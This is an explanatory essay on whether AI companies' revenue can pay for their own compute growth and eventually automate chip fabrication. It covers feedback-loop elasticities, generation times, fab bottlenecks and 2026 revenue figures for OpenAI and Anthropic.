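# Can AI progress pay for itself? The loop from AI revenue to chips, and whether it reaches the labour in chip factories

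## The loop from AI revenue to chips and back

Companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic sell access to AI models and spend much of what they earn on computing power. The computing power helps them build better models, which earn more. Some forecasters think this cycle could drive AI progress until AI also does the work of making chips, after which chip production could grow without human labour. The cycle is the revenue–compute loop, where "compute" means the computing power that developers use to train, test and run their models. The argument has five links:

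1. Better models earn more, because they can do more of the work that customers will pay for.
2. Revenue funds compute, both directly and by persuading investors and lenders to put up more money.
3. Funding yields more chips, first from existing factories and later from new ones.
4. More chips yield better models, and more copies of them running at once.
5. Better models automate more work. Programming comes early; in the end the work includes jobs in fabs, the factories that make chips on silicon wafers.

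The first four links already form a loop. *How AI-driven feedback loops could make things very crazy, very fast*, an article from the careers-advice charity 80,000 Hours, explains why it might speed up. If the stock of chips doubles, a company can run twice as many copies of its model, which should bring in nearly twice the revenue. It also has twice the compute for training, so each copy should be better and earn more.

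Chip sellers give much the same account. Nvidia, which takes the largest share of spending on AI chips, wrote to shareholders in its *Annual Review* (2026): "Compute produces intelligence, intelligence drives demand, and demand drives more compute." Nvidia has an obvious interest in people believing this. Its version leaves out the fifth link. The same letter lists the electricians, pipefitters, welders and ironworkers that the building boom needs, and presents their jobs as one of the boom's benefits.

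### What the compute is for

AI developers use compute for training, research and inference. Training is the long calculation that adjusts a model's internal numbers until it performs well. In research, developers try out new designs, data mixtures and settings before training, mostly in smaller experiments. Inference is running the model to answer a question or carry out a task, which is what customers pay for.

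Training the model that finally goes on sale takes a surprisingly small share. Dylan Patel, who founded the semiconductor research firm SemiAnalysis, estimated in August 2026, in Dwarkesh Podcast's *Dylan Patel*, that a leading developer puts about 50 per cent of its compute into research, 10 per cent into training the model itself and 40 per cent into inference. When Anthropic trained its Mythos model, by his account, the main run drew under 200 megawatts for about two months, at a time when the company had gigawatts at its disposal. (A gigawatt of compute, the industry's usual measure of capacity, is the AI chips and their equipment that together draw a billion watts. Dylan Patel put OpenAI at 2 gigawatts and Anthropic a little lower at the start of 2026, and expected both to pass 5 by the end of the year.)

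A chip's owner can use it to earn money today or to help make the next model, and the loop depends on both. Dylan Patel expects developers to move compute from paid inference to research even as inference becomes more profitable, though he admits few others share this view. Nvidia reports that inference has already overtaken training as the main use of its products. The two accounts may be compatible, because Nvidia sells to the whole industry and because training a model also involves generating huge numbers of practice answers, which is inference work that brings in no revenue.

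### From silicon wafer to data centre

An AI chip is a processor built for AI work. The most common kind is the GPU, or graphics processing unit, which Nvidia designs; Google's equivalent is the TPU. Each chip starts as part of a wafer, a bare disc of silicon. ASML's *Strategic report*, part of the Dutch toolmaker's annual report for 2025, describes the steps for making a single layer of circuitry. Machines deposit a thin film on the wafer and coat it with a light-sensitive chemical. A lithography machine then projects a pattern onto it, baking and developing fix the pattern, and reactive gases etch away the unwanted material. The chip factory, or fab, repeats this for each layer, with hundreds of steps and quality checks, and turning a wafer into finished chips can take six months. Only ASML makes the extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines needed to print the finest layers.

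The processor needs memory chips to feed it data, and other fabs make those. In the March 2026 Dwarkesh Podcast episode *Dylan Patel*, Patel said that one gigawatt of Nvidia's Rubin chips takes about 55,000 wafers from the 3-nanometre manufacturing process, 6,000 from the older 5-nanometre process, and 170,000 wafers of memory. Nearly three-quarters of the wafers are therefore for memory. Packaging then joins processor and memory into one unit. Servers hold the units, and a data centre supplies the servers with power, cooling and network connections.

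A customer's payment goes first to an AI developer such as Anthropic or OpenAI. The developer rents most of its compute from cloud companies (Amazon, Microsoft, Google, Oracle and newer firms such as CoreWeave), which build and run the data centres. The cloud company buys chips from Nvidia, which owns no fabs and sends its designs to TSMC, the Taiwanese manufacturer that leads the world in advanced processors. SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron supply the memory. TSMC and the memory makers buy their EUV machines from ASML, which relies on the German firm Carl Zeiss SMT for their optics.

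Real companies can fill several of these roles at once. Google designs its own chips, rents them out, sells some to Anthropic and competes with Anthropic, and Dylan Patel reports that OpenAI has begun to deploy chips of its own. Money still flows down the chain from the developer towards Zeiss, and chips come back up. Expansion takes longer further down the chain. A data centre can be built in under a year, and a fab in two or three.

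### Where the argument came from

In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), the mathematician I. J. Good argued that a machine better than any human at every intellectual activity could design still better machines, since designing machines is one of those activities. He called the result an "intelligence explosion".

Carl Shulman, then a research associate at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, applied the idea to chips and factories in 2023, in Dwarkesh Podcast's *Carl Shulman (Pt 1)*. He said that while the amount of computation a dollar buys grew a million-fold, the research effort needed to keep up that progress grew 18-fold, so computing performance doubled more than four times for each doubling of effort. If AI did the research, each doubling of compute would also double the research workforce, and the industry would gain researchers much faster than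 the problems got harder. He added that if the work also needs an input AI cannot supply, that input eventually limits the pace.

Software research comes first in Shulman's sequence. A better algorithm runs at once on every chip already installed, whereas a better chip design improves only the chips made afterwards. He thought this stage could begin once AI contributed about as much to research as the human researchers do, even if it did not equal people at everything. AI might make that contribution through thousands of calls to cheap, individually weak models.

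Companies can fund AI progress one stage at a time, deciding at each whether the next, larger training run looks worth the cost. Common estimates in 2023 put the cost of training GPT-4 at $50 million to $100 million. Shulman was sure that companies would spend $1 billion on a training run, and thought they could reach $100 billion if each model kept opening up new uses. He put the world's wage bill, the upper end of what AI might earn, at $50 trillion to $70 trillion a year. The host, Dwarkesh Patel, gave a hypothetical example in which a model that costs $100 million and earns $500 million leaves $400 million for its successor.

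Shulman argued that existing fabs could switch from other products to AI chips. Nvidia had accounted for less than a tenth of TSMC's revenue in 2021, and much of that was for video games, so he saw room for more than a tenfold increase in AI chip production. A trillion-dollar training run would need new fabs, which take years to build. But he reasoned that a chip doing the work of a top engineer around the clock might earn close to $10 million a year and cost tens of thousands, so buyers could pay ten times the normal price to get fabs sooner.

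The first half of the loop has largely happened. Nvidia's annual revenue was $25 billion when Shulman spoke; in August 2026 Nvidia reported $96.2 billion for a single quarter. In March 2026, Dylan Patel said that Nvidia had become TSMC's largest customer and that essentially no more capacity could be taken from phones and personal computers. The slower half remains, in which making more AI chips requires building more fabs.

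Shulman also described how the sequence could stall at about this point. Companies might spend $100 billion on a training run and find that the models still cannot do enough of the research. By then, the companies would already have drawn in the spare fabs, the big research budgets and the physicists willing to change fields. He called this redirection "a one-time thing", after which compute could grow only about as fast as the economy.

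If the models are good enough, AI labour goes wherever it earns most. As the gains from software run out, it moves to designing chips, then to developing new manufacturing processes and building more fabs. Manual labour then becomes scarce. Manufacturers made only hundreds of thousands of industrial robots a year, so in Shulman's account people do the physical work. A worker with no training puts on a headset, and an AI that understands every part of the process talks them through each movement. He pointed out that even in an advanced factory, workers spend much of their time looking and deciding, and less of it moving things.

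Car plants then switch to making robots, as American industry switched to making weapons in the Second World War. The car industry made over 60 million vehicles a year, and Shulman estimates that the same mass of machinery would make a billion human-sized robots. The robots build factories, which build more robots, and people stop doing the physical work too. In a later interview, 80,000 Hours' *Carl Shulman on the economy and national security after AGI (Part 1)*, Shulman describes the end point as an economy whose growth depends on how fast machines can copy all of its parts, including chips.

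The early steps in this sequence depend on things companies were already doing in 2023, but the late ones depend on machines that did not yet exist. Shulman's figures for them come from the car and robot industries, whose workplaces are different from fabs.

### Three loops inside the argument

Shulman's account combines several feedback loops. *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025) separates them by what AI improves. In the software loop, AI improves algorithms, training data and other techniques that get more out of the same chips. In the chip technology loop, AI does the research and design work of companies such as Nvidia, TSMC and ASML, so each chip does more. In the chip production loop, AI and robots build and run more fabs, and mine and transport the raw materials, so there are more chips.

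| Loop | What grows | How revenue feeds it | Physical work in fabs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software | What a given chip can achieve | Pays for research staff and compute at AI developers | People can go on doing it |
| Chip technology | The quality of each chip | Chip and tool sales pay for research at the suppliers | People can go on doing it |
| Chip production | The number of chips | Pays for fabs, tools and robots | AI and robots take it over |

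The loops overlap a little. A better manufacturing process can also get more chips out of the same fabs, and Davidson and colleagues concede that counting exactly three loops is somewhat arbitrary.

They expect AI to take over the work in the order of the table. Software research comes first because it happens entirely on computers, and AI developers own the data needed to automate it, know their own working methods and get results quickly. The software loop has the shortest time lags, and chip production probably has the longest. Chip research is also mostly thinking, but its tasks are more varied and someone has to test the ideas on physical equipment. Much of the knowledge also passes from master to apprentice at companies that are not AI developers, so there is less data to train a model on. Chip production comes last because it combines all kinds of mental and manual tasks along the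 whole supply chain, and robotics has been one of the slower parts of AI. The earlier loops would keep running when the later ones start.

Shulman arrived at the same order, partly because a new chip design does nothing for chips already in use. That matters less when new chips quickly become a large share of the stock. 80,000 Hours estimates that about half of all AI computing power comes from chips made within the past year, so a better design could reach much of the total fairly soon. The stronger reason to expect software to go first is that the hardware work is harder, especially in the fabs.

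Revenue can increase the number of chips without any of Davidson and colleagues' three loops. The industry now grows when developers order more chips and TSMC builds another fab and hires people to run it. The chip production loop begins only when AI and robots build and run the fabs, because until then extra AI doesn't add to the workforce that makes chips.

The revenue–compute loop could therefore repeat many times while people still work in every fab. It might also eventually stop for lack of robots. 80,000 Hours argues that intelligence that can't do physical work eventually loses its value, because once everyone has a hundred experts checking each small decision, the next chip earns less than it costs to make. That leaves two questions, which may have different answers: whether each round of revenue buys enough compute to bring in the next, and whether the loop ever reaches the labour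 in the fabs.

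## What it would mean for the loop to sustain itself

People who expect AI to bootstrap itself may be making any of three claims:

- The loop is self-financing: the revenue of AI companies pays for the growth of their compute, without new money from investors or lenders.
- The loop shows self-sustaining acceleration: growth speeds up although no input from outside the loop increases.
- Production is self-reproducing: machines and factories can make more of themselves, with all their inputs, without human labour.

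Each of the three can hold without the others, but they are easy to confuse because an economy of robots that built fabs at an ever faster rate could satisfy them all.

Suppose a company has 200 units of compute, earns enough from them to buy 20 more, and spends a tenth of that revenue on compute. It buys 2 units and grows by 1 per cent. When it has 400 units, it earns enough for 40, buys 4 and again grows by 1 per cent. *Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?* (2025), a note from Forethought, an Oxford research institute, applies these numbers to any system that turns inputs into outputs. If 400 units earned only enough for 30, the company would buy 3 and grow by only 0.75 per cent, but it would still be paying for its growth out of revenue. For growth to speed up at the same rate of reinvestment, revenue has to more than double when compute doubles. In Forethought's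 accelerating version, 400 units earn enough for 80 and 800 units earn enough for 320, so growth rises from 1 to 2 to 4 per cent.

OpenAI was in the reverse position for part of 2026, when its growth sped up but investors paid for it. Revenue rose nearly 50 per cent in the third quarter, after a slower period, according to The Information's *OpenAI Revenue Jumps to $10 Billion in Third Quarter*. The operating loss for the same quarter was more than $10.9 billion, according to Landymore (2026), in *OpenAI Is Sustaining Enormous Losses*. By December the company was on track to burn $45 billion in cash over the year and another $40 billion in 2027, according to The Information's *OpenAI Expects Cash Burn to Surge to $45 Billion This Year* (2026). The faster growth was also brief. At the end of November, annualised revenue had been roughly flat at $50 billion for two months, and OpenAI had cut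 its fundraising target from $30 billion to $20 billion, according to Huxiu's *OpenAI被困在增长里* (2026). Because investors' money comes from outside the loop, even the fast quarter was not evidence of self-sustaining acceleration.

If a complex of mines, power plants, fabs and robots could build a complete copy of itself every three years with no human labour, and each copy did the same, the number of complexes would grow by about 26 per cent a year. That is far faster than any large economy grows, but the rate would stay constant. The economists Trammell and Korinek also distinguish machines that replicate themselves, which would raise the growth rate dramatically, from machines that improve themselves, which would speed up the change further. Forethought thinks replication and improvement would probably happen together, since robots that can build anything would presumably also help to design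 better robots. Scarcer raw materials would tend to slow growth. The complex would not have to finance itself, because a government could pay for it.

Acceleration doesn't require robots either. If AI improved its own algorithms quickly enough, progress could speed up on the chips already installed, with people still working in every fab. Davidson and colleagues think it is about as likely as not that this software loop alone could accelerate progress.

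### How much of an improvement comes back

Whether growth speeds up depends on how strongly each link in the loop responds to the one before. Economists measure this response with an elasticity, the percentage change in an output when one input rises by 1 per cent and the others stay fixed. If 1 per cent more compute raises revenue by 0.8 per cent, the elasticity of revenue with respect to compute is 0.8. The elasticity of Y with respect to X is ∂log Y / ∂log X. When Y = Xᵃ, the elasticity is a, so if a = 0.5, doubling X multiplies Y by about 1.4.

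A link with an elasticity of 1.5 turns a 1 per cent improvement into 1.5 per cent, and a following link with an elasticity of 0.8 turns that into 1.2 per cent. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) therefore defines the strength of a loop as the product of the elasticities round it. A strength of 1 separates loops whose improvements grow with each round from loops whose improvements shrink.

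Suppose a developer makes its models 10 per cent better, on some measure of the useful work they do. The table shows the effect of that improvement over five turns of the revenue–compute loop, for first returns of 5, 10 and 12 per cent.

| Gain in model quality | Loop strength 0.5 | Loop strength 1 | Loop strength 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original improvement | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| Turn 1 | 5% | 10% | 12% |
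| Turn 2 | 2.5% | 10% | 14.4% |
| Turn 3 | 1.3% | 10% | 17.3% |
| Turn 4 | 0.6% | 10% | 20.7% |
| Turn 5 | 0.3% | 10% | 24.9% |
| Total, compounded | 21% | 77% | 149% |

With a strength of 0.5, the total improvement never reaches 22 per cent, however many turns follow. With a strength of 1, the models improve at a steady rate, and with 1.2, each gain is larger than the last. The difference between 1 and 1.2 is small after one turn, but after five turns the models are 1.8 times as good as before the improvement with a strength of 1, and 2.5 times as good with 1.2.

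A developer with a weak loop can still progress quickly, because human researchers and new investment keep adding improvements from outside the loop. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (Burtsev, 2026) makes this point with a "reproduction number" for AI research, similar to the one for an epidemic. Gains multiply from cycle to cycle when the number is above 1 and fade when it is below 1. More money or more researchers can speed up progress without changing that number, and a loop that has only just passed 1 may at first look like ordinary growth. Rapid AI progress alone is therefore poor evidence of how strong the loop is.

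Because the elasticities multiply, one low value can outweigh several high ones. In an invented example of the revenue–compute loop, the elasticity is 1.5 from better models to revenue, 1 from revenue to funding, 1 from funding to chips and 0.8 from chips to better models. The product is 1.2. If the fabs were full, 10 per cent more spending might buy only 2.5 per cent more chips, with the rest going on higher prices. The elasticity from funding to chips would then fall to 0.25 and the product to 0.3. The elasticity from better models to revenue would have to rise from 1.5 to 5 to bring the product back to 1.

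Cunningham and colleagues add the strengths of loops that feed the same improvement, so two loops of strength 0.6 would together pass the threshold that neither reaches alone. The scale used to score a model's quality matters little, because a scale that makes quality look twice as responsive to chips also makes revenue look half as responsive to quality, and the two changes cancel.

Any of these numbers can change. Suppose training a model takes two processes, each using 50 units of compute, and AI can improve only one of them. Halving the compute that process uses cuts the total from 100 units to 75. Halving it again gives 62.5, then about 56, but the total will always stay above 50. The other process has become a bottleneck, something so necessary and slow to improve or expand that more of everything else adds little. Cunningham and colleagues expect such "growth spurts", in which a loop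 passes 1 for a while and then drops back.

### How long each turn takes

Loop strength measures the size of each return but not how long it takes to arrive, and a return of 12 per cent in three months is different from the same return in three years. Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, uses the term "generation time" in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) for the time a loop takes to go round once. The term comes from the study of populations, epidemics and nuclear chain reactions. Ord argues that generation time determines which kinds of explosive growth are possible.

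His clearest example comes from the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff, who in 1985 imagined AI doing all the research that keeps computers getting faster. Each doubling of computing speed also doubles the speed of the AI researchers, so the next doubling takes half as long. If the first takes two years, the second takes one year, the third six months, and so on. Infinitely many doublings fit into four years, so computing speed passes every finite level before year four. On a graph, the curve climbs towards a vertical line at year four, called a vertical asymptote.

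If each doubling must take at least three months, because somebody still has to make the new chips, the doublings come after 2, 3, 3.5 and 3.75 years, and every three months from then on. At year four computers are 32 times as fast as at the start, and after that they become 16 times faster every year. This is still extraordinary growth, but it is exponential again, with a constant rate and no date at which speed becomes infinite.

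Each turn of the loop adds a finite amount, so the loop can reach a vertical asymptote only if infinitely many turns fit into a finite time. The time per turn must therefore shrink towards zero. If every turn takes at least three months, only finitely many can happen before any given date. The time per turn must also shrink fast enough. Turns of 1, ½, ⅓ and ¼ of a year, and so on, approach zero, but their sum grows without limit, so the loop never reaches the asymptote. Ord shows that no increase in the gain per turn can make up for turn times that don't shrink fast enough.

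Many economic models treat feedback as instantaneous. They make the rate of improvement proportional to Aʳ, where A is the capability of AI, so any r above 1 produces a vertical asymptote. With a fixed delay, growth can be faster than exponential without an asymptote. If every turn of the loop takes a year, the growth rate in the last column of the table above climbs from 12 per cent to 14.4 and then 17.3, but the quality of the AI models is finite in every year. Ord regards this as the default form of explosive growth and doubts that anyone in the field expects a literal infinity. An economic model with an asymptote must stop being accurate by the date the asymptote is reached.

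Chips make the floor hard to avoid. The waiting times in the table below come from Davidson and colleagues. The last column assumes three months for the software loop, one year for chip technology and three years for chip production.

| Loop | What each turn waits for | Time | Turns in six years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software | Training a new model | About three months | 24 |
| Chip technology | Bringing the new technology into fabs, then printing a stock of new chips | Many months | 6 |
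| Chip production | Building new fabs | Years | 2 |

Some parts of each loop are quicker. Developers can adjust a trained model in much less than three months, and a fab can start printing a new chip design within weeks. Producing enough new chips to matter takes longer. Davidson and colleagues estimated in 2025, from the growth of Nvidia's revenue, that printing as many AI chips as already existed would take about 12 months. Cunningham and colleagues cite a newer estimate that the number of chips doubles every 7 months. A developer that wanted new chips only for its largest training run could get them sooner.

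Burtsev gives a formula for how these delays limit growth. If a gain takes a fixed time to come back, it can grow no faster than ln(R) divided by that time, where R is the reproduction number. This means it can grow at most R-fold per turn. With R at 1.2, gains can roughly double in a year if a turn takes three months, grow 20 per cent a year if it takes one year, and grow about 6 per cent a year if it takes three. To keep up with the three-month software loop, a loop that has to wait three years for a fab would need an R of nearly 9.

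The time the revenue–compute loop takes to complete a round depends on whether existing fabs have room for more AI chips. While they do, spending can lead to a better model in perhaps a year or so. Once they are full, part of each round has to wait for a new fab. Investors can shorten the wait by paying for a fab based on revenue that AI companies expect but have not yet earned. A strictly self-financing loop would have to earn the money first, so it might be slower than one that uses outside money.

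AI may also shorten the delays. Davidson and colleagues suggest that it could find faster ways to build fabs, and that companies would work harder on this as quicker sources of progress ran out. Ord agrees that generation times could fall a lot but expects each to reach some minimum. He notes that the loops range from seconds, when an AI rewrites the software that gives it tools and instructions, to decades, when engineers develop a successor to EUV lithography. He thinks the loops that take seconds are unlikely to produce much progress because they don't change the model.

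### Every profitable industry reinvests

A sceptic can fairly reply that none of this is new. Profitable companies have always used their earnings to expand, and some products have always helped to make their successors. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) acknowledges that better chips run better chip-design tools. No one expects those industries to accelerate for ever. 80,000 Hours gives the example of electric light. It changed the world, but people did not keep buying more lamps once they had enough.

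The sceptic is right that an AI company that paid for all its own chips would be a successful business, unusual only for its size. The difference between AI and other businesses lies in labour. A bakery can spend its profits on a second oven, but it still needs a baker to use it, and its bread can't do the baker's work. Whole economies face the same limit. As 80,000 Hours explains, a country can reinvest its output in machines but not in more workers, and the same workers with twice the machinery produce less than twice as much.

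The chip industry ran into this limit in its research. Cunningham and colleagues report that in industries from farming to semiconductors, if the research workforce stays the same size, a 1 per cent advance in technology raises the flow of new improvements by well under 1 per cent. Chipmakers therefore had to keep hiring researchers. If AI did the research, as Shulman imagined, the loop would supply its own researchers. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) finds that this can offset the growing difficulty of finding new ideas if the loops together are strong enough.

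For most of history, the economy was a loop that produced its own labour. More food meant more people, who grew more food and thought of better ways to farm. By Forethought's figures, the human population took 1,100 years to double from its level in the year 0, and the next four doublings took 660, 140, 60 and 40 years. Population later stopped growing in step with the economy, which 80,000 Hours says is why economic growth has been steady for the past century. With AI and robots, more output would again mean more workers.

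But they would have to replace nearly all the labour. If people still had to do a tenth of the work on every fab, the same number of people working at the same pace could build at most ten times as many fabs, no matter how many robots did the rest. Factories would also still need electricity, land and minerals, which AI might help to find or use better but could not replace with labour. And as long as the loop runs on revenue, somebody has to want what the additional chips produce.

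## Whether better models bring in more money

Customers are spending far more on AI than they did a year ago. Anthropic took in $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up from $1.4 billion a year earlier, according to *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026). OpenAI took in $10 billion, almost three times as much as a year earlier, according to *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (The Straits Times, 2026). Both companies' revenue grew by nearly half from the previous quarter, which was a recovery for OpenAI but a slowdown for Anthropic, whose revenue had grown 144 per cent the quarter before.

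Companies and newspapers more often quote a run rate, which scales recent sales to a full year. Anthropic multiplies its usage fees for the past 28 days by 13 and its monthly subscription fees by 12 (Ehsan, 2026, *Anthropic Says Its Revenue Run Rate Jumped*). One strong month can therefore raise the figure a lot.

| Run rate | End of 2025 | May 2026 | July–August | End of September | Latest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
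| Anthropic | $9bn | $47bn | $65bn | $71bn | $81bn (end of October) |
| OpenAI | about $20bn | – | over $40bn | about $50bn | about $50bn (end of November) |

Anthropic's figures up to July come from Free Press Journal's *Anthropic's Revenue Run Rate Tops $65 Billion Ahead Of Expected IPO*. The later ones come from Ehsan, who calculated the September figure. OpenAI's figures come from PYMNTS's *OpenAI's Revenue Run Rate Tops $40 Billion as IPO Nears* (2026) and EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s Annualized Revenue Holds at About $50 Billion Through November* (2026).

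The two rows are not quite comparable. If a customer pays $100 for a model through a cloud company, Anthropic can record the full $100 as revenue and list the cloud company's cut as an expense. OpenAI records only its own share of some such sales. *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported* (Mills, 2026) found that OpenAI's run rate would have been about $70 billion by Anthropic's method. The two companies were therefore roughly level in September, although the published figures put Anthropic more than $20 billion ahead.

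### Revenue against the forecasts

Most forecasters expected less than this. The writer Benjamin Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared 18 months of predictions with what happened. Superforecasters, the people with the best record of predicting geopolitical events, expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined run rate of $90 billion by the end of 2026, but they passed $100 billion in July. *AI 2027*, a scenario of unusually fast AI progress, put the largest AI company's revenue at $38 billion a year in September 2026. By Todd's figures, Anthropic's was about $65 billion a year at that point.

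Todd's forecast may turn out too high. He predicted a run rate of $225 billion for the leading developers by the end of 2026, and the latest figures for OpenAI and Anthropic add up to about $131 billion, or about $150 billion if OpenAI counted sales as Anthropic does. *OpenAI revenue gap came from ‘OpenAI’s own investors’* (Dina, 2026) reports that in October OpenAI expected to reach $70 billion by the end of the year, but according to EconoTimes its quarterly performance was nearly 20 per cent below its internal projections. Anthropic has also warned investors that its growth will slow, possibly sharply.

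### Better than last year's model, or better than a rival's

Revenue and model quality have both risen, but that alone doesn't show that one caused the other. The third quarter of 2026 offers some evidence, because Anthropic's business slowed while OpenAI's rebounded. The AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, blames Anthropic's slowdown on its models. He writes that users disliked several versions of Opus, that its Fable model had problems over data retention, and that OpenAI's Astra was impressive. The Information links OpenAI's rebound to demand for its newer models and business products. But OpenAI also cut its prices aggressively at the same time, and Mowshowitz mentions claims that AI use dips seasonally in the third quarter.

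Mowshowitz is describing quality relative to a competitor. A developer that overtakes its rival can win the rival's customers without anyone spending more on AI, and then one company's loop speeds up while the other's slows down. For the industry to buy more chips, customers must spend more in total. That happened between the second and third quarters, when the two companies' combined revenue rose from about $18 billion to about $27 billion, so OpenAI's recovery did not come out of Anthropic's sales.

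### Revenue per megawatt

A developer can also earn more just by renting more chips. To see whether its models are getting better at turning compute into money, analysts divide its annual revenue by the power its chips draw. Revenue per megawatt depends on how much work a megawatt of chips can do in a year, the price of that work, and how much of it the developer sells. If a new model does three times as much work on the same chips and the price of that work halves, revenue per megawatt rises by half, provided customers buy all of it.

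Dylan Patel, an industry analyst, says in the August 2026 interview *Anthropic & OpenAI will have most of the world's compute by 2028* that OpenAI lost money each time it ran GPT-4 for a customer on Nvidia's Hopper chips. He thinks that by 2026 Anthropic had earned as much as $50 million a year per megawatt of inference, several times what the compute cost. These are his estimates, not figures from company accounts, and they are inconsistent. Elsewhere in the interview he puts current revenue per megawatt at $30 million to $40 million a year for leading developers and over $60 million for Anthropic.

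Anthropic's published revenue makes the middle of that range plausible. If the company had about 5 gigawatts of compute when its run rate reached $81 billion, and used 40 per cent of it to serve customers, it was earning about $40 million a year per megawatt of inference. Across all its compute, including research and training, the figure was about $16 million per megawatt, up from about $5 million at the start of the year, when it had a little under 2 gigawatts and a run rate of $9 billion. Revenue had grown nine times while compute had grown about two and a half times. Some of the difference surely comes from better models, and some from a larger sales force and from customers still getting used to the models they already had.

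The price of old chips is separate evidence. In the March 2026 interview *Deep dive on the 3 big bottlenecks to scaling AI compute*, Dylan Patel estimates that an H100, the Nvidia chip that developers were buying in 2023, costs about $1.40 an hour to own and run over five years. Some AI developers signed contracts of two to three years to rent H100s at up to $2.40 an hour, even though newer chips do much more for the money and might have been expected to push the rent down to about $1 by 2026.

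Dylan Patel's explanation is that the same chip now runs a better model. GPT-5.4 is cheaper to run than GPT-4, so an H100 produces more output with it, and that output is worth more. He guesses that the whole market for GPT-4's output might have been between a few billion and tens of billions of dollars, and that GPT-5.4's was probably over $100 billion. But he adds that chips are also scarce, and that if buyers could get as many of the newest chips as they wanted, the rent on an H100 would fall no matter how good its model was.

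He expects revenue per megawatt to reach at least $50 million by the end of 2027, and perhaps $70 million to $80 million. Dwarkesh Patel, his interviewer, thought even $100 million was too low if models keep improving at the current rate.

### Falling prices

Any given AI ability quickly becomes cheaper. The research group Epoch AI, in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (2026), estimated that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls about 13-fold a year. In one especially steep case, the cost of scoring 75 per cent on a PhD-level science test fell from about 30 cents a question in January 2025 to about 0.04 cents within 18 months. At the 13-fold rate, a developer that kept selling the same ability would need about 13 times as many sales each year to earn the same amount.

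Falling prices hurt the loop less than they seem to, because much of the fall comes from using less compute to answer each question. If a megawatt can answer 13 times as many questions at a thirteenth of the price, it still earns the same, so long as customers ask 13 times as many. Whether they do depends on the task. A household that needs one tax return a year won't buy more when the price falls, but a company that used to have AI check only the riskiest parts of its software may buy far more once it can afford to check every line.

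Developers also sell new abilities over time. In March 2026 Dylan Patel said that all the revenue was on the best models, where customers pay for work that last year's models could not do. At Anthropic, for example, Nolan reports that price reductions and discounts took about $600 million off revenue between the second and third quarters. Revenue still rose by $5.4 billion, so the cuts took away only about a tenth of what the company would otherwise have gained. OpenAI's experience is less clear, because it grew by nearly half in the quarter when it was cutting prices, but its run rate then stopped rising.

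Competition can make prices fall more than costs do. Some developers, such as the Chinese company Moonshot, publish open models that anyone can download and run. Dylan Patel says that anyone can get a rack of Nvidia chips, install Moonshot's Kimi, and sell its output for more than the compute costs. For work that Kimi can do, Anthropic can't charge much more than these sellers do. It can charge a premium only for work that needs a better model, and that premium shrinks whenever open models catch up.

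Dwarkesh Patel suggests one reason why customers might stay with the best model anyway. Suppose a good apple costs $2 and a poor one $1, and a tax then adds $1 to each. The good apple now costs one and a half times as much as the poor one instead of twice as much, so more people choose it. Economists call this the Alchian–Allen effect. Expensive compute might work like the tax. If customers have to pay a lot for chips whichever model they use, a little extra for the best model matters less. But this works only if both models need about the same compute for the job. If the better model needs twice as much, customers also pay twice as much for compute.

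Money still reaches the chipmakers when people use cheap open models, because somebody has to rent the chips to run them. But a company that sells Kimi's output doesn't have to fund the research for Kimi's successor, whereas Anthropic has to earn enough to run its current models and develop the next ones.

### What customers keep, and how slowly they buy

Dylan Patel thinks that users get most of the value from even the most expensive models. He believes Jane Street, a trading firm that also sponsors the podcast, earns far more from using AI in financial markets than Anthropic makes in profit by selling it. Meta, which is rumoured to have once accounted for as much as 10 per cent of Anthropic's business, can use the models to improve its advertising and keep people on its sites for longer.

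A model could become much more useful without its developer earning much more, because buyers may pay far less for a product than it is worth to them. Economists call this difference consumer surplus. In *Using massive online choice experiments to measure changes in well-being* (2019), Brynjolfsson, Collis and Eggers asked Americans how much they would have to be paid to give up various online services. For search engines, which are free to use, the median answer was $17,530 a year.

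Some of this value may return to the loop. Meta builds its own data centres, and if AI makes its advertising more profitable, it can buy more chips. Customers also come back for more because they get a surplus. Ehsan reports that the number paying Anthropic at least $100,000 a year rose from just over 950 to more than 11,900 in the year to September 2026. Most of their fees depend on usage, though, and could fall as quickly as they rose.

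Most companies have been slower to change how they work. For *Firm Data on AI*, Yotzov, Barrero, Bloom and colleagues (2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. About 70 per cent of their firms used AI, but more than 80 per cent reported no effect on employment or productivity over the past three years. The executives used it for an hour and a half a week on average. They expected it to raise productivity by 1.4 per cent over the next three years, which would be useful but far short of replacing a workforce.

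The survey came out early in 2026, before most of that year's revenue growth. Adoption is still low, but it has also been faster than forecasters expected. Todd reports that most of them thought people would use AI for 4 per cent of work tasks by the end of 2025, and the actual share was 5.7 per cent. Developers could therefore go on growing for some time by selling today's models to companies that hardly use them. But if those companies have to reorganise first, each turn of the loop takes longer, and the loop grows more slowly even if the money eventually arrives.

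### Models that nobody can buy

A model earns nothing from customers until its developer releases it. In August 2026 Dylan Patel pointed out that OpenAI was holding back Astra and Anthropic a successor to Mythos, partly because of regulation and worries about safety. He argued that if this went on, revenue per megawatt would stall and might fall, because rivals would catch up with the best models on sale. He thought this was the main thing that could stop the two companies from outbidding everyone else for compute.

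The delays have done limited damage so far. In June the US government used export controls to make Anthropic switch off its two most advanced models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, according to Bianews' *太猛！Anthropic年化营收攀升至650亿美元* (2026). Anthropic's run rate still rose from $47 billion in May to $65 billion at the end of July. The interruption was temporary, and customers could keep using its other models. OpenAI eventually released Astra, and by October Mowshowitz listed it among the reasons Anthropic had lost ground.

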